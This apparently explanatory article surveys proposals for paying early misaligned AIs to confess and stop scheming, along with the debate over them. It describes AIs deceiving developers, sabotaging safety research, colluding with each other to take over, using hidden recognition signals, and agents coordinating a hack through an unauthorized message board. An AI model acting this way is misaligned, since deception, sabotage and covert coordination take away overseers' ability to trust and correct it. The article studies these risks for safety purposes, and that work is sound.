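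*Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, develops this idea. A *schemer* is an AI that appears to cooperate while secretly working against its developers. The post describes a hypothetical early schemer that is too weak to take over and expects its developers to replace it. It sabotages safety research undetected where it can, and a stronger misaligned successor later seizes power. A deal with the first AI might have prevented this.

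In the proposed deal, developers would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In exchange, the AI would show that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage, report security flaws and reveal any signals that AIs use to recognize each other. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its promises. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless.

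The post calls an AI "early" if it has no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Suppose such an AI values full control at 100. Staying silent is then worth at most about 1 to it, so it should take an offer worth 5 if it thinks people are more than 20 percent likely to honor it. An AI with a 30 percent chance of taking over would want an offer worth more than 30, even if it trusted people completely.

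The early AI might hope for a reward from its successor instead. But the two may have different goals, and they can't negotiate because the successor doesn't exist yet. The post compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers opening the gates in the hope that the attackers will be grateful. A city may have too many possible traitors to pay them all to stay loyal, but developers might need to pay only one or a few AIs.

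These deals depend on the AIs being divided. If people and AIs were two united sides, and each side valued every additional share of the future as much as the last, one side could gain only if the other lost. Lukas Finnveden, also at Redwood, considers deals more promising when AIs have different goals and struggle to trust one another. An AI may be easy to satisfy if it wants something that takes few resources to provide, but people might give it that even without a deal, in which case promising it would change little.

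*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later post, sorts what people could buy from an AI by how easily they could check it. They could verify a demonstration of misalignment at once. They might need years to judge whether an AI had done its best on alignment research, and they might never be sure that it had given up all its plans to take over. If AI improves quickly, there may also be little time to bargain, because a system that is too weak to need a deal could soon become strong enough to refuse one.

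Paying for confessions can also encourage the behaviour people want to stop. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed. An AI might respond by scheming more and keeping the evidence to sell. Peter Salib, a law professor, told Transformer that confessing might be a bad deal for the AI anyway, since its developers could then modify it or decide not to release it.

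An AI's honest confession that it is misaligned may not persuade anyone. A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that the AI might have no convincing proof, and suggested paying something for an admission and more for evidence.

### Would AIs prefer to deal with each other?

People can divide AIs only if at least one AI would rather deal with people. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with others, misaligned AIs from competing projects work together to take over. In July 2025, Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's criticism of the scenario (Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*), and the comments became a debate about whether such AIs would cooperate.

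Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against people and divide what they won. A commenter, GideonF, replied that one of three such AIs might do better by helping people defeat the other two in exchange for 80 percent of future resources than by joining the other AIs for a third. If both plans were certain to work and the AI was 90 percent sure of getting its third, it should side with people if it thought they were more than 37.5 percent likely to keep their promise.

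Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought no real deal with a superintelligence was possible, because people couldn't check or enforce its promises, and it would betray them once they stopped being useful to it. Asking it for tools to verify the deal wouldn't help, because it could design the tools to mislead them. This argument applies to trusting a superintelligence with a share of power. It has less force against trading with an early AI for evidence, which people could check before giving anything in return.

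Tom Davidson asked why AIs would trust each other more than they trust people. A single defector could report all the others, and people can make their offers openly and through the courts. AIs that plotted together would be planning to lie and break the law, which would give each of them reason to doubt the rest. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning.

Finnveden answered that capable AIs would probably find ways to communicate and to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so none would have to rely on the others' promises. People might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. Finnveden put the chance that people would offer enough below 50 percent, even if a large, credible offer would prevent a takeover.

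Davidson accepted that very capable AIs would eventually get good at making deals while people might not. But a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and the offer could be small if the AI wanted little. The two disagreed mainly about whether people would be competent and generous enough to make a deal, and less about whether one could work.

In August 2026, Redwood Research and METR, an AI evaluation organization, published an investigation of a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents had coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorized message board. The incident supports Finnveden's view that AIs will find ways to communicate. It is weaker evidence that AIs with different goals would keep a bargain, since these agents all came from one company.

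### Would an AI believe the offer?

An AI has good reason to distrust people who offer it money. Its developers control much of what it sees, can train it on false documents and often test it with invented situations. In *Strategy-Stealing Argument Against AI Dealmaking*, Nardo (2025) uses this to argue that deals can't work. For every honest offer, there is a fake one that the AI can't distinguish from it. The fake produces the same behaviour and costs less, so a rational developer would choose it. A sophisticated AI can work this out, so it ignores real offers too.

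Readers disputed almost every step. Convincing fakes may be hard to make, because small details give them away. In one test, a single odd use of the word "the" made Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, suspicious. An AI could also ask for proof from an outsider whose writing style it knew well. A developer who expected to make more offers would have a reputation to protect, though a record of keeping small promises might not make a very large promise believable.

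*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives another reason for hope. An AI may as well assume that people don't control everything it sees, because if they do, its choices hardly matter. It can then ask whether faking the evidence for an offer would have taken more resources than honouring the offer would. An AI that does advanced AI research should be good at judging this. But the post concedes that current AIs have no secure source of information, and it suggests stopping some research that makes it easier to give AIs false beliefs.

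Even an AI that believed the offer might expect people to take the payment back. It can't own property or sue, and a single company can't promise what future governments will do. The post therefore favours small payments that people make soon and can't reverse. But small payments may not tempt an AI with large ambitions.

Developers could also tell AIs when to expect honesty. Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, August 2025) proposed that companies never deceive AIs about deals. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops the idea. Under that policy, as Transformer describes it, real offers would carry a special "honest" tag, and companies would compensate AIs that they had deceived in safety tests. One drawback is that many useful tests depend on making an AI believe something false.

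By the end of 2025, LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)* listed ten posts, few of which reported experiments. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving its developers. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than promising to pass its objections on to Fish. An AI can therefore respond to an offer, but having its objections heard may have mattered more to this one than the money.

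*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes letting AIs run companies that can own assets and make contracts. Authorities could seize the assets of those that misbehaved, and the rest would have a reason to stop rogue AIs that threatened their trade. The paper acknowledges that an AI might use the wealth to prepare a takeover, but argues that misaligned AIs would otherwise gather resources where people were less likely to notice.

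Mohseni finds that commitments between people and AI, whatever their form, are most likely to hold if the two sides make them while people still have leverage. People would therefore have to make their offers before they had clear proof that the offers were needed.
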